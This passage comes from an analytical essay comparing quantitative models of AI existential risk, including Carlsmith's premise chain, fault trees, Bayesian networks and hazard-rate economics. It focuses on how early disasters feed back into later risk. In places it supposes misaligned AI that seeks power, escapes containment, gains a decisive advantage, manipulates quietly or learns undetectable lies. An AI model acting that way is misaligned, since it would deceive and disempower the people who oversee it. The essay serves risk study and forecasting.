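If an existential catastrophe follows a fraction q of the recoverable ones, the total risk rises by 14.3 × q percentage points. A q of 5 percent adds 0.7 points, and a q of 30 percent adds 4.3 points, bringing the total to 16 percent. This assumes that the original 11.7 percent covers only futures in which the first catastrophe is existential. If it already includes some two-stage disasters, part of the addition counts them twice.

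Setting q to zero, as the tree does, assumes that every recoverable catastrophe makes civilization permanently safe from AI, which would take an extraordinarily successful braking response. If a recoverable catastrophe had no effect on later danger, q would be about 12 percent, as for any other future, or somewhat less because less of the century would remain. That alone would add as much as 1.7 percentage points.

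The essay counts mixed cases as loss of control, which also hides the order of events. If a pandemic caused by misuse started a race that ended in a takeover, the essay would count only the takeover. If q is 30 percent and all the later catastrophes are takeovers, loss of control rises from 5.7 to 10 percent while everything else stays at 6 percent. The essay bases its advice to grantmakers on these two figures being nearly equal, and in this case they are not.

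The essay does mention feedback in an appendix, where it says the 26 percent would be higher if warning shots never came or failed to trigger meaningful action. But it doesn't assign a number or a branch to either possibility.

The competition branch would be a natural place to include the effects of disasters. Under intense competition, 50 percent of the tree's catastrophes come with a fast takeoff and 69 percent with misaligned AI. Under mild competition, the figures are 30 and 57 percent. A disaster that set off a race would move a future from the mild group to the intense one and change every later branch. But competition comes first in the tree, before anything has gone wrong, so no disaster can affect it.

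### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* covers one risk source, misalignment, and asks whether it will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith is worried about systems that can make and carry out plans, understand what they would gain from having power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as research, hacking or persuasion. He breaks the argument into six premises and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true. In 2023, a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, answered the same questions.

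| Premise, given the ones above it | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| Deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
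| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

Carlsmith's probabilities multiply to about 5 percent. He raised his estimate to more than 10 percent in May 2022, and warned that even his central estimate had varied between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood.

An early harm would most affect the premises about damage and loss of power. A trillion dollars is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which civilization would easily survive. On Carlsmith's numbers, there is an 8 percent chance that misaligned systems do that much damage by 2070 without going on to disempower humanity, so a survivable disaster is more likely than the catastrophe. Unlike the scenario tree, the chain allows for a second disaster, since Carlsmith asks whether power-seeking disempowers humanity "in aggregate". His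 40 percent estimate for that premise therefore has to account for everything that governments and companies might do after the first disaster.

The 65 percent for damage also depends on how people respond to warnings. Carlsmith expects a good number of warning shots before any failure on that scale, so the premise can be true only if people did not respond to them adequately. He thinks this is quite possible, for three reasons. Developers may fix the behavior without fixing the cause, as when they penalize a system for lying and it learns to tell only lies that they can't detect. More capable systems will be better at predicting what people will catch, so the warnings could stop while the problem remains. And even if everyone understood the danger, less cautious companies might go ahead anyway and put pressure on the rest. Carlsmith compares this to climate change, where scientists first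 calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and governments have still not solved the problem.

That reasoning produces a single number, which people could reach from opposite beliefs about feedback. Suppose two forecasters both think warning shots are 80 percent likely. One believes that trillion-dollar damage has a 60 percent chance after warning shots and an 85 percent chance without them, because warnings make people careful. The other believes the chance is 70 percent with warning shots and 45 percent without, because warnings make companies rush to deploy defensive systems. Both average out to 65 percent, and both get 5 percent for the whole chain. But they should disagree about trying to provoke dangerous behavior in contained settings so that people see it early, a policy that Carlsmith considers likely.

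The superforecasters' answers suggest that they disagree with Carlsmith mainly about how people would respond. Multiplying the probabilities of the first three premises gives 42 percent for the superforecasters and 21 percent for Carlsmith, so they thought it twice as likely that people would face strong incentives to build systems that are hard to make safe. For damage and loss of power together, the figures are just over 1 percent for the superforecasters and 26 percent for Carlsmith, a twentyfold difference. Better estimates of when AGI will arrive would do little to resolve this difference.

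### A version with sliders

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023), part of a wider project on modeling AI risk, presents Carlsmith's chain as an interactive model in Analytica, a program for building diagrams of linked variables. Users can set each probability with a slider or choose the estimates of experts who reviewed Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy.

The median result among the reviewers is 9.15 percent, but they disagree widely. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* includes an estimate of 0.00002 percent from the philosopher David Thorstad. To represent the disagreement, the Analytica model fits a curve to the reviewers' answers to each question and multiplies the curves together. On one of its charts, about 10 percent of experts would put the risk above 17 percent, and about 5 percent above 27 percent. A later chart has half of experts below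 1 percent, which is hard to reconcile with a median of 9.15 percent.

Part of the explanation is probably that multiplying spread-out numbers lowers the median of the result, even when the average stays the same. When the model widens the uncertainty around Carlsmith's own inputs, the median risk falls from 5 percent to about 0.75 percent, while the mean hardly changes. Someone looking at the median might conclude that being less sure makes the world safer. The article calls this an illusion, because decisions should depend on the mean. For two uncertain probabilities x and y, the mean of the product is

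E[xy] = E[x] E[y] + cov(x, y)

The last term, the covariance, is positive if x tends to be high when y is high. The model sets it to zero, although according to the article the true value probably isn't zero.

Feedback from an early harm could easily make the probabilities of later steps positively correlated. Suppose racing and braking are equally likely after a disaster. Under racing, a large AI catastrophe has an 80 percent chance of happening, and if it does, the human response has an 80 percent chance of failing. Under braking, both chances are 20 percent. Each chance averages 50 percent across the two cases, so multiplying the averages gives a 25 percent chance that both happen. The true figure is half of 64 percent plus half of 4 percent, or 34 percent.

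These two steps correspond to Carlsmith's premises about damage and loss of power, and each has only one slider. Someone who had run a workshop on the model commented under the article that, to set the damage slider, a user must average over worlds where people have already deployed aligned AI for defense, where warning shots led to a strong response, where a misaligned system appears too suddenly for any response, and where takeoff is slow but every system is misaligned. Another finding from the workshop was that some takeovers don't fit the chain. For instance, an AI that gained power through quiet manipulation might never do a trillion dollars of visible damage.

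Users may also be too pessimistic about the human response. The article describes a "sleepwalk bias", the tendency to underestimate how hard other people will work to avoid a disaster they can see coming. Cold War rivals, for example, avoided nuclear war despite their hostility. A warning that something terrible will happen unless people act is easy to mistake for a prediction that it will happen. With a single slider, users cannot separate how likely a warning is from how well people would respond to it.

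### A chain that disasters can interrupt

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, a 2023 paper by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders entered in the same contest as the scenario tree, forecasts the development of transformative AGI itself. It defines transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all human work, including physical work, at no more than the cost of human labor. The forecast requires ten conditions to be met by 2043.

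| Step, given the ones above it | Probability |
|---|---|
| Developers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail development | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI do not derail it | 90% |
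| Wars do not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |

The probabilities of the first five steps multiply to about 1 percent. The chance of avoiding all five derailments is 38 percent, which brings the overall probability down to 0.4 percent.

Unlike the scenario tree, this chain lets a disaster change the path of AI development. The probabilities of disasters also depend on AI progress, so the derailments are partly endogenous. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders judged that wars, heavy regulation and engineered pandemics would be more likely in a world on track for transformative AGI than otherwise, and natural pandemics less likely. An event counts as a derailment only if it delays transformative AGI past 2043, which most wars and pandemics would not do.

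A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the chain confuses the chronological order of events with their logical order. If the first five steps had only a 1 percent chance of happening by 2043, in worlds where they did happen they would probably finish just before the deadline, leaving little time for a war or pandemic to derail them. Sanders replied that the derailments happen before transformative AGI exists. The first five probabilities apply to a world without derailments, and the other five give the chance of avoiding derailment, which makes the chain consistent.

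But it corrects in only one direction, and the same critic pointed out that extreme events could also speed development up. He or she suggested three: an international race like the space race, a boom in AI investment, and an expensive superintelligence that supplies the missing scientific breakthroughs. If each had a 5 percent chance of putting the world on track for transformative AGI by 2043, the total probability would rise from 0.4 percent to about 14 percent. Even at 1 percent each, it would be about 3 percent. The reply conceded that including such events was reasonable and led to much higher numbers.

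The imbalance arises because so few futures start on track to meet the deadline. If only 1 percent do, a braking response can remove at most that 1 percent, while a racing response can act on the other 99. The critic accepted that most futures might miss the deadline by decades, which would make them hard to speed up enough. Still, a model that includes only braking responses could be badly wrong about a war over Taiwan, which might destroy the main source of advanced chips but might also persuade governments to pay for a crash program.

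The forecast's deadline is 17 years away, but its software and cost steps already look too pessimistic. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. None of the five kinds of derailment has stopped development so far. This progress does not refute the forecast, since Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected "stunning advancements" and the outcome they forecast also requires cheap robots and far more chips and power. Setting the first three steps to 100 percent and leaving the rest unchanged raises the overall probability to about 10 percent.

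### Do long chains force low answers?

Ten steps that are each 90 percent likely have a 35 percent chance of all happening, and at 80 percent each the chance is 11 percent. Critics of long chains call this the multiple stage fallacy. Carlsmith lists three ways it can distort an estimate like his. People may be reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so that every added step lowers the result. The conclusion may also come true by a route that skips some of the steps. And people may find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened, and so adjust their estimates of the later ones too little.

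A well-known example of the last mistake is Nate Silver's argument that Donald Trump would have to survive a series of stages to win the Republican nomination. A candidate who survived the first few was probably much stronger than he had seemed, and so was likely to survive the rest. AI disasters could work the same way. In the example with racing and braking, the human response fails half the time on average. But a large catastrophe is much more likely under racing, where the response also fails more often, so once a catastrophe has happened, the chance that the response fails is 68 percent. A forecaster who still answers 50 percent has not accounted for the catastrophe being evidence of racing.

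Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this objection. They admitted that a framework with ten factors is "almost fated to produce low odds", but argued that their steps were generic enough to leave room for many routes and that they had conditioned each step on the ones before. When a reader suggested in the discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* that the steps were correlated, the reply was that they are "massively correlated". The 46 percent for chips and power is therefore far higher than it would be if it were not conditioned on the earlier steps.

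They are right that multiplying conditional probabilities is exact for any number of steps, as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier steps and no other route leads to the outcome. It is less clear that their estimates meet these conditions. Sanders accepted that the odds of a war over Taiwan derailing development might be too high, because they reflected today's concentration of chip factories there and not a world that had already expanded production massively. Better algorithms, faster learning, cheaper operation and more capable robots could also come from the same progress, in which case the steps would tend to succeed or fail together.

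Carlsmith's defense is that avoiding long chains is also risky, because a single direct guess can hide how many things have to go wrong. He also tried rewriting his argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. He acknowledged that this is weak evidence, because he already knew the answer from the longer version. The superforecasters' results are more worrying. Their six answers multiply to 0.2 percent, but their overall estimate for the same chain was 1 percent. They gave 6 percent when asked directly about an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, given AGI by 2070. The later date and the assumption of AGI must explain some of that increase, but perhaps not all.

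Long chains can make the future look safer or more dangerous, depending on whether catastrophe or survival is the outcome that requires many steps. The Analytica article mentions a published argument of the second kind, in which superintelligence leads to disaster unless people first solve six technical problems. Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, argues that Carlsmith's framing biases readers toward low risk estimates because it asks whether humanity avoids a catastrophe, when the goal should be a state in which catastrophe has become extremely unlikely. A world that has just brought a trillion-dollar AI disaster under control has avoided catastrophe so far but may be far from that state.

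Adding an early harm to a model doesn't necessarily lower the estimated risk of takeover. In a chain, a takeover can't follow if any step fails, but in a tree the branches with and without an early disaster both continue, and either can end in a takeover. In the earlier worked example, racing after a disaster raised the total risk.

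## Causal graphs of AI catastrophe

A scenario tree needs a new set of branches for every combination of earlier events, so ten yes-or-no questions produce 1,024 end points. A causal graph shows the same questions as ten nodes, with an arrow wherever one answer affects another. This makes it much easier to see which influences a model includes. The three best-developed graphs of AI takeover have several arrows from takeoff speed to danger, or from danger to people's willingness to build AI, but none has an arrow from an early disaster back to takeoff speed.

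### A fault tree for superintelligence

Engineers use fault trees to work out how a nuclear plant or an aircraft could fail. They put the disaster at the top and work backward to its possible causes. An AND gate means all the conditions below it must hold, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough. An event tree works forward from a first failure to its possible consequences, much like the scenario trees described earlier. According to Jackson and colleagues, a 1975 study of reactor safety was the first to use both methods on a large scale.

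*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree for one kind of takeover, in which an AI improves itself until it is superintelligent, gains a decisive strategic advantage (enough power to dominate the world) and uses that power catastrophically. Six conditions must all hold for this to happen. Self-improvement to superintelligence must be possible, someone must build a system that can do it, and attempts to contain that system must fail. People must also fail to give it safe goals, it must not develop safe goals by itself, and nothing must deter it from acting on unsafe ones.

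The fault tree places takeoff speed under containment. A hard takeoff is too fast for people to intervene, while a soft one gives them time. Barrett and Baum also add nodes for decisions, with arrows to the events each decision could affect. These additions turn parts of the tree into an influence diagram. For example, an arrow runs from enhancing human abilities, perhaps with brain-computer interfaces, to soft takeoff but not to hard takeoff, because even enhanced humans could not keep up with a hard one.

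The structure of a fault tree can affect its result as much as the probabilities do. Barrett and Baum assign no probabilities, but they list four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into an AI before takeoff, such as stable goals and openness to correction. They do not know whether one kind would be enough or whether an AI would need all four, so they label the gate that combines the measures' failures "AND/OR?". If each measure independently had a 30 percent chance of failing, the chance that the precautions fail would be less than 1 percent if any one measure is enough, and 76 percent if the AI needs all four.

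The tree does not include survivable attacks because they are not a step toward this kind of takeover. Such an attack could still easily change the probabilities, and not always in the expected direction. Barrett and Baum cite researchers who think an AI built earlier would take off more slowly because it would have weaker hardware and tools. If so, a disaster that delayed AI by ten years would give people more time to design safe goals but might also make the eventual takeoff faster.

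### From takeoff speed to takeover

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes a much larger graph from the project that also produced the slider version of Carlsmith's chain. The graph covers the whole path from computer hardware to catastrophe, and takeoff speed affects the modeled outcome in two main ways.

The first is through misalignment. In this graph, human-level AI ends up misaligned if developers neither align it in advance nor correct it as they go. Faster progress leaves less time to notice and fix bad behavior, so correction is less likely to work. The speed of progress matters much less if developers aligned the system before switching it on.

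The second is through decisive strategic advantage. Faster growth tends to widen the gap between the leading project and its rivals. In the simplest case, the leader attacks nobody and grows until it accounts for more than half of the world economy. If it starts at 1 percent and the rest of the economy stands still, it has to double in size 6.6 times. Its rivals have more than six years to catch up if it doubles once a year, but less than seven months if it doubles once a month, so a one-year lead would be decisive only in the second case.

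A takeover by a single misaligned project requires both misalignment and a decisive advantage, and takeoff speed affects the chance of each. Multiplying the average chances would therefore understate the risk, as in the earlier example with racing and braking. A graph with takeoff speed as a shared cause accounts for this automatically, while a user of the slider version has to remember to adjust for it.

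The arrows into takeoff speed come from questions about technology: whether AI capabilities will suddenly jump, whether AI will rapidly improve itself, and how hard further improvements will be. None comes from an accident, an attack or a government's response. A race to build human-level AI, which can increase budgets and secrecy, is an input at the start of the graph, while catastrophes are outputs at the end. An arrow from an AI disaster back to the race would create a feedback loop, and the builders acknowledge that the model handles such loops poorly.

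They also say they ignore the possibility of recovering from a temporary loss of control, so early harms of this kind have no node of their own. In the graph, people can learn from an AI's mistakes, but what they learn can only make the AI better aligned, not make governments slow down or race.

Many arrows in this graph represent evidence rather than causation. One runs from the date of human-level AI to the number of scientific breakthroughs still needed, because an early date would suggest that few are needed. The inference is reasonable, but if a government delayed AI by ten years, that would not increase the number of breakthroughs needed. Using a graph to predict a policy's effects therefore requires checking that the relevant arrows are causal.

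### A Bayesian network with numbers

Toby Pilditch, a specialist in modeling complex inferences, built a Bayesian network for takeover by misaligned AI. A Bayesian network is a graph in which each node has a table of probabilities, one for every combination of answers at the nodes that point to it. Pilditch's network has 11 yes-or-no nodes and is modeled on how courts assess guilt. The AI needs a motive (misaligned goals), the means (enough power to cause a catastrophe) and an opportunity (a way around human control). Someone must also be able to build the AI and want to build it.

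In the table for whether people want to build and deploy an AI, the probability is 80 percent if they can't see its dangerous properties and 1 percent if they can see that it has the wrong goals and could escape their control. The prospect of a disaster can therefore slow AI development in this network, although an actual disaster can't.

Pilditch ran the network 10,000 times for each year, varying the inputs to reflect uncertainty and disagreement. The risk of catastrophe averaged 1.7 percent by 2070 and 6.5 percent by 2100. Given that someone has built AGI, the figures were 5.3 and 11.2 percent.

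Working through the tables with only the central estimates for 2070 gives a similar risk, 1.6 percent. That figure averages a risk of 2.9 percent if people can't see the AI's dangerous properties and 0.2 percent if they can.

Warning shots could obviously affect what people see. Pilditch mentions them in explaining several of the probabilities, but the network has no node for them. Adding one could change the total, because a warning shot would affect several nodes that the network treats as unrelated. Suppose, for illustration, that a warning shot has a 50 percent chance of happening and has these effects:

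| Probability in 2070 | Pilditch's estimate | After a warning shot | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can't see the AI's dangerous properties | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| People don't understand the systems it will run in | 40% | 10% | 70% |
| Those systems would let an AI cause a catastrophe | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| **Risk of catastrophe** | **1.6%** | **0.3%** | **4.2%** |

The invented figures in the first three rows average out to Pilditch's estimates, but the total risk rises from 1.6 to 2.3 percent because futures without a warning shot tend to have all three weaknesses at once. An estimate based only on the averages would be almost a third too low, even if every average were correct.

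The network also treats each year separately, so a failure in 2050 cannot affect what happens in 2051. Pilditch suggests linking the years in a later version.

### Why a graph cannot contain a loop

A standard causal graph or Bayesian network is acyclic, meaning no path of arrows leads back to its starting point. In a Bayesian network, the probability of a particular future is the product of the probabilities at each node. These products must add up to 100 percent across all possible futures, but they generally don't if the graph contains a loop.

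Suppose a disaster has a 40 percent chance in a fast takeoff and a 10 percent chance in a slow one, and a fast takeoff has an 80 percent chance if there is a disaster and a 50 percent chance if there isn't. Multiplying the two conditional probabilities for each combination gives 32 percent for a fast takeoff with a disaster, 30 percent for a fast takeoff without one, 2 percent for a slow takeoff with a disaster, and 45 percent for a slow takeoff without one. These add up to 109 percent, which is impossible because the probabilities of the four outcomes must add up to 100 percent.

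The loop can be removed because feedback takes time. The pace of AI this year affects the chance of a disaster this year, which affects the pace next year. A dynamic Bayesian network gives each year its own copy of every node, so all the arrows point forward in time.

Here is a small example with three periods. Without restraint, the terminal hazard (the chance of a terminal catastrophe) is 5 percent a period. With restraint, it is 2 percent. In each period, an unrestrained world that survives has a 10 percent chance of a disaster, and half of these disasters lead to restraint that lasts. In symbols, if U is the share of futures that begin a period without restraint and V is the share that begin it with restraint, the shares at the start of the next period are

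U′ = U × (1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.1 × 0.5)

V′ = V × (1 − 0.02) + U × (1 − 0.05) × 0.1 × 0.5

| Period | Start without restraint | Start with restraint | Terminal catastrophe in the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 90.3% | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| 3 | 81.5% | 8.9% | 4.3% |
| **Total** | | | **13.9%** |

If disasters never led to restraint, the total risk would be 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3 percent. Feedback therefore lowers the risk by only 0.4 percentage points, even though restraint cuts the hazard by more than half. The reduction is small because disasters are rare and only half of them lead to restraint. Feedback also can't reduce the first period's risk, and a disaster in the third period happens too late to help.

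Raising the chance of a disaster to 30 percent a period brings the total risk of catastrophe down to 13.1 percent. Adding more periods increases the effect of feedback by more. Over ten periods, with a 10 percent chance of a disaster in each, feedback lowers the total risk from 40.1 to 36.0 percent. With a 30 percent chance, the total falls to 30.5 percent. Feedback therefore lowers the risk substantially only if early disasters are frequent and there is enough time to act on them. In an 18-month takeoff, governments might have time for only one serious response, and a disaster near the end would come too late to serve as a warning.

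If governments adopted restraint from the start, without waiting for a disaster, the three-period risk would be 5.9 percent.

Restraint can also prolong the danger. If it stretched the takeoff from three periods to eight, the total risk at 2 percent per period would be 14.9 percent, slightly more than the risk over three unrestrained periods. A slowdown reduces total risk only if it lowers the risk per period enough to offset the extra periods, or if people use the extra time to make AI safer.

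### A model with the loop inside

Another way to include feedback is to model quantities that change continuously, which engineers and economists call system dynamics. These models can contain loops because each quantity affects how fast the others change, not their current values.

*Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*, a 2026 project, uses this method to model the response to AI harms. In the model, more capable AI causes more harm, which increases public grievance. That grievance leads to regulation, which slows capability growth. Industry lobbying weakens this feedback loop, and activism strengthens it.

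A smaller model from the same project shows when regulation can stop AI from growing. It includes capability, which speeds up its own growth, and a limiter such as regulation, which responds to the gap between the two. The following equations reproduce the behavior that the project describes, where C is capability, L is the limiter, a is how fast capability accelerates and b is how fast the gap turns into new regulation:

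dC/dt = a(C − L)

dL/dt = b(C − L)

The gap shrinks only if b is larger than a. If b is smaller, capability keeps growing exponentially, and if the two are equal, it grows linearly. Even when regulation shrinks the gap, capability could rise well past a dangerous level if b is only slightly larger than a. If a is 50 percent a year and b is 100 percent, capability rises by an amount equal to the original gap before leveling off. If b is 60 percent, it rises by five times that gap.

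The full model treats harm as a smooth "incident rate", although the harms that change public opinion are often headline events that arrive unpredictably. This hides the difference between a future with an early disaster and one with none, which the three-period example represents. The full model's sensitivity to its inputs has not yet been tested, so it helps explain how feedback might work but can't yet show how strong that feedback is.

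### Harms that accumulate

Early harms matter because people react to them, but they could also do lasting damage. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh proposes an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which many smaller AI-related harms gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes irreversible collapse. She contrasts this with the "decisive" hypothesis, in which a powerful AI takes over more or less directly.

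Suppose society suffers one small harm, such as a wave of fraud or a loss of trust in elections, in each of ten periods. Each period also has a 5 percent chance of a major shock, such as a cyberattack, and each earlier harm makes that shock 10 percentage points more likely to cause collapse. Society would survive a shock in the first period, but a shock in the tenth, after nine small harms, would cause collapse 90 percent of the time. Over all ten periods, the risk of collapse is about 20 percent. If society could repair half of the damage from each harm, the risk would be about 11 percent.

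The cyberattack in such a collapse would not have been fatal without the earlier damage, though an investigator might reasonably blame misuse. No AI system would have to be superintelligent or misaligned. In a sudden takeover, by contrast, a healthy society might fall as quickly as a weak one, and aligning or containing the most powerful systems would matter much more than repairing institutions.

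The two hypotheses can also differ on which takeoff speed is riskier. A slow takeoff gives people more time to correct a misaligned AI, but it also leaves more time for damage to build up. If accumulated damage were the main danger, a slow takeoff could be riskier than a fast one, and slowing the takeoff might increase the risk unless it also reduced the everyday harms.

Some research covers both sudden and gradual catastrophe. Chin maps separate pathways for sudden and gradual loss of control. Frontier laboratories typically test for sudden loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, but they don't usually test for gradual loss of control. The MTAIR graph includes a collapse in which a sudden shock hits an economy that has come to depend on misaligned AI. However, it treats dependence as either present or absent, so it can't show damage building up gradually.

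Harms that build up slowly may provoke little response. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, give three reasons why such harms are hard to see: no single event attracts attention, it is hard to prove that AI caused the harm, and nobody is sure what to measure. For example, a chatbot might repeatedly tell a lonely user that other people can't be trusted. Each reply could look supportive, and the user's growing isolation could have many other causes.

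Li and colleagues do not claim to have shown that chatbots do this. Their evidence comes mostly from social media, where one study found that people who received approval for expressing moral outrage expressed more of it later. But if they are right about visibility, the most frequent harms could be the least likely to lead to restraint. The three-period example depended on disasters that were both frequent and noticed.

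### What models of single attacks can do

The most practical work on AI risk models since 2025 covers much shorter pathways. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, estimate the yearly damage from a particular type of attack in six steps:

1. Choose a scenario, defined by an attacker, a target and a method.
2. Break it into the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that each stage succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack.
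3. Estimate these numbers for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose evidence about AI capabilities, such as scores on a hacking test.
5. Ask experts how a given score would change each number.
6. Combine the answers in a computer simulation that keeps track of their uncertainty.

Suppose 20 criminal groups each attack five hospitals a year. An attack has three stages, with success rates of 50, 40 and 50 percent, so 10 percent of attacks succeed. If each successful attack causes $10 million in damage, the expected damage is $100 million a year. An AI that raised the success rate of the middle stage from 40 to 80 percent would double the expected damage.

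A model like this is useful for deciding whether to release an AI system. It shows which stage AI makes easier, where safeguards would help most, and how the damage compares with a limit a regulator might set. Murray and colleagues have tested the method mainly on cyberattacks. They expect it to work for biological weapons and loss of control too, but not for diffuse harms that cascade over time, such as job market disruption. They also admit that there is little data on real AI-related harm to check the results against.

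None of the six steps accounts for how one year's attacks might affect the next year's. Repeating the steps every year would capture new defenses or regulations after they appeared but would not predict them.

Jackson and colleagues compare this approach with a proposal to set safety limits using Bayesian networks. These networks handle dependence better, since they can show, for instance, that a late stage of an attack is possible only if the earlier stages succeeded. But they become hard to compute as they grow, and experts struggle to supply well-calibrated probabilities for them. Jackson and colleagues conclude that no current method can handle all the variables in AI risk, or how they affect one another over time. Traditional methods also assume that engineers can list the possible failures in advance, which is reasonable for a reactor but much less so for a general-purpose AI.

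### Too many probabilities?

A common objection to these graphs is that they need more probabilities than anyone can supply. For yes-or-no questions, each extra arrow into a node doubles the number of probabilities it needs. The final node in Pilditch's network has five incoming arrows, so it needs 32. The whole network needs 73. Of these, 43 must be zero, since an AI that nobody has built can't cause a catastrophe, but the other 30 are judgments. Adding recent disasters as an influence on people's willingness to build AI would double the probabilities for that willingness from 16 to 32. Barrett and Baum's tree would need 30 numbers just to describe how encouraging safety research affects the ways in which safe goals can fail.

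Few of these numbers are based on data. Experts asked to supply dozens of them might get tired or careless, and the result could look far more precise than it is.

The best reply is that fixed weights require the same guesses but leave them unstated. Someone who gives fast takeoff a probability of 50 percent, whatever happens first, has either assumed that governments' response to a disaster would make no difference or mixed some other guess into the 50 percent, where nobody can examine it. *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI* reports that the model's builders became less certain as they worked, because making their assumptions precise enough for calculation exposed gaps they had not noticed.

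This reply shows that leaving an arrow out is itself an assumption, but it doesn't show that a larger graph gives a better answer. A forecaster's overall judgment might be more accurate than the product of 30 poor guesses. People can test this on short-term events by comparing both kinds of forecast with what happens, but not on human extinction.

Analysts can also reduce how many numbers they need. Wisakanto and colleagues, whose method Murray and colleagues describe, ask only for broad probability bands that cover several orders of magnitude. Assuming that each cause works independently cuts the numbers needed for a node with five causes from 32 to about five, but it rules out cases in which two causes are far more dangerous together. Dynamic graphs can reuse the same table in every period, which is why the three-period example needed only four numbers: two hazard rates, the chance of a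 disaster and the chance that it leads to restraint.

Modelers can also check which guesses matter before spending much effort on them. In the three-period example, raising the no-restraint hazard rate from 5 to 6 percent increases the total risk from 13.9 to 16.4 percent, while leaving out feedback changes it by only 0.4 points. Someone who wants the total should therefore work on the hazard rate first. But a government deciding whether to draw up emergency plans needs to know the chance that a disaster leads to restraint, which a model without feedback doesn't include.

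## Economic models in which danger and pace determine each other

In the three-period graph, the modeler assigns a probability that restraint follows a disaster. Economists instead try to derive restraint from what companies and governments stand to gain or lose. In their models, faster development is usually more dangerous, and the danger influences how fast people choose to go. Greater danger slows competitors down in some of these models, but in others it makes no difference or speeds them up. The effect depends largely on whether one company's restraint would help prevent the disaster.

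### Adding up hazards

To find the chance of surviving several months, an estimator has to multiply the chances of surviving each one. Hazard rates are easier to work with because they add up. Their total over a whole takeoff is the cumulative hazard, H, which determines the probability of catastrophe, P:

H = ∫ λ(t) dt

P = 1 − e⁻ᴴ

Here λ(t) is the hazard rate at time t. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives the example of a hazard of 1 percent a month that lasts a year. The cumulative hazard H is then 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe P is about 11 percent. P is slightly smaller than H because each month's hazard applies only if the catastrophe has not already happened.

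An H of 0.69 halves the chance of survival, and another 0.69 halves it again, so a 75 percent risk corresponds to an H of about 1.39. A 40 percent risk corresponds to an H of about 0.51. Lowering the risk from 75 to 40 percent therefore means removing 63 percent of the hazard, although the risk itself falls by only about half.

The same reduction in H also lowers P more when the initial risk is lower. Reducing H by 0.1 lowers P by 7.9 percentage points if the risk starts at 25 percent, but by only 2.6 points if it starts at 75 percent, because the remaining hazard would probably cause a catastrophe anyway.

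### Using a capable model and building a stronger one

Gan separates two kinds of hazard, following Nick Bostrom. State hazard comes from keeping an existing model in operation. It accumulates every month because the longer a deployed system runs, the more chances it has to act against its developer. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It accumulates with each unit of capability gained, however long the advance takes.

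If safety research achieves nothing, the cumulative hazard of a takeoff is

H = ∫ h(F) t′(F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF

F is capability, h is the state hazard per month, k is the step hazard per unit of capability, and t′(F) is the number of months spent on each unit. Slowing down increases t′ and therefore the first integral. The second integral doesn't contain time.

Suppose the state hazard is 2 percent a month and the steps add a total of 0.3 to H. An 18-month takeoff has an H of 0.36 + 0.3, or 0.66, which is a 48 percent risk. Stretching it to 36 months raises H to 1.02 and the risk to 64 percent, because the companies take the same steps but spend twice as long exposed to dangerous systems.

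If safety research instead removed 8.3 percent of the remaining hazard every month, and companies spread the steps evenly, the risk would be 28.5 percent over 18 months and 27 percent over 36. The benefit of the extra time would then slightly outweigh the extra exposure. That benefit would be much larger if most of the danger came near the end of the takeoff, as in Gan's model.

### A takeoff fitted to an illustrative scenario

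Gan models a laboratory that, at full speed, devotes 50 percent of its computing power, or compute, to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to serving customers. Its compute doubles every six months.

Capability rises from 0 at the start of takeoff to 1 at its end. Quadrupling the compute for capability research doubles the speed of that research. AI also helps with the research, so by the end of takeoff the same compute produces progress ten times as fast. Capability therefore rises slowly for about a year and then goes from 0.5 to 1 in the last three months.

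Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces both kinds of hazard by the same proportion:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e⁻ˢ

A faster pace of development, dF/dt, raises the hazard directly through the steps. It also affects S, since a laboratory that moves faster reaches each level of capability with less safety knowledge. If a regulator caps the hazard, the danger also determines the pace, because the laboratory has to slow down whenever it reaches the cap.

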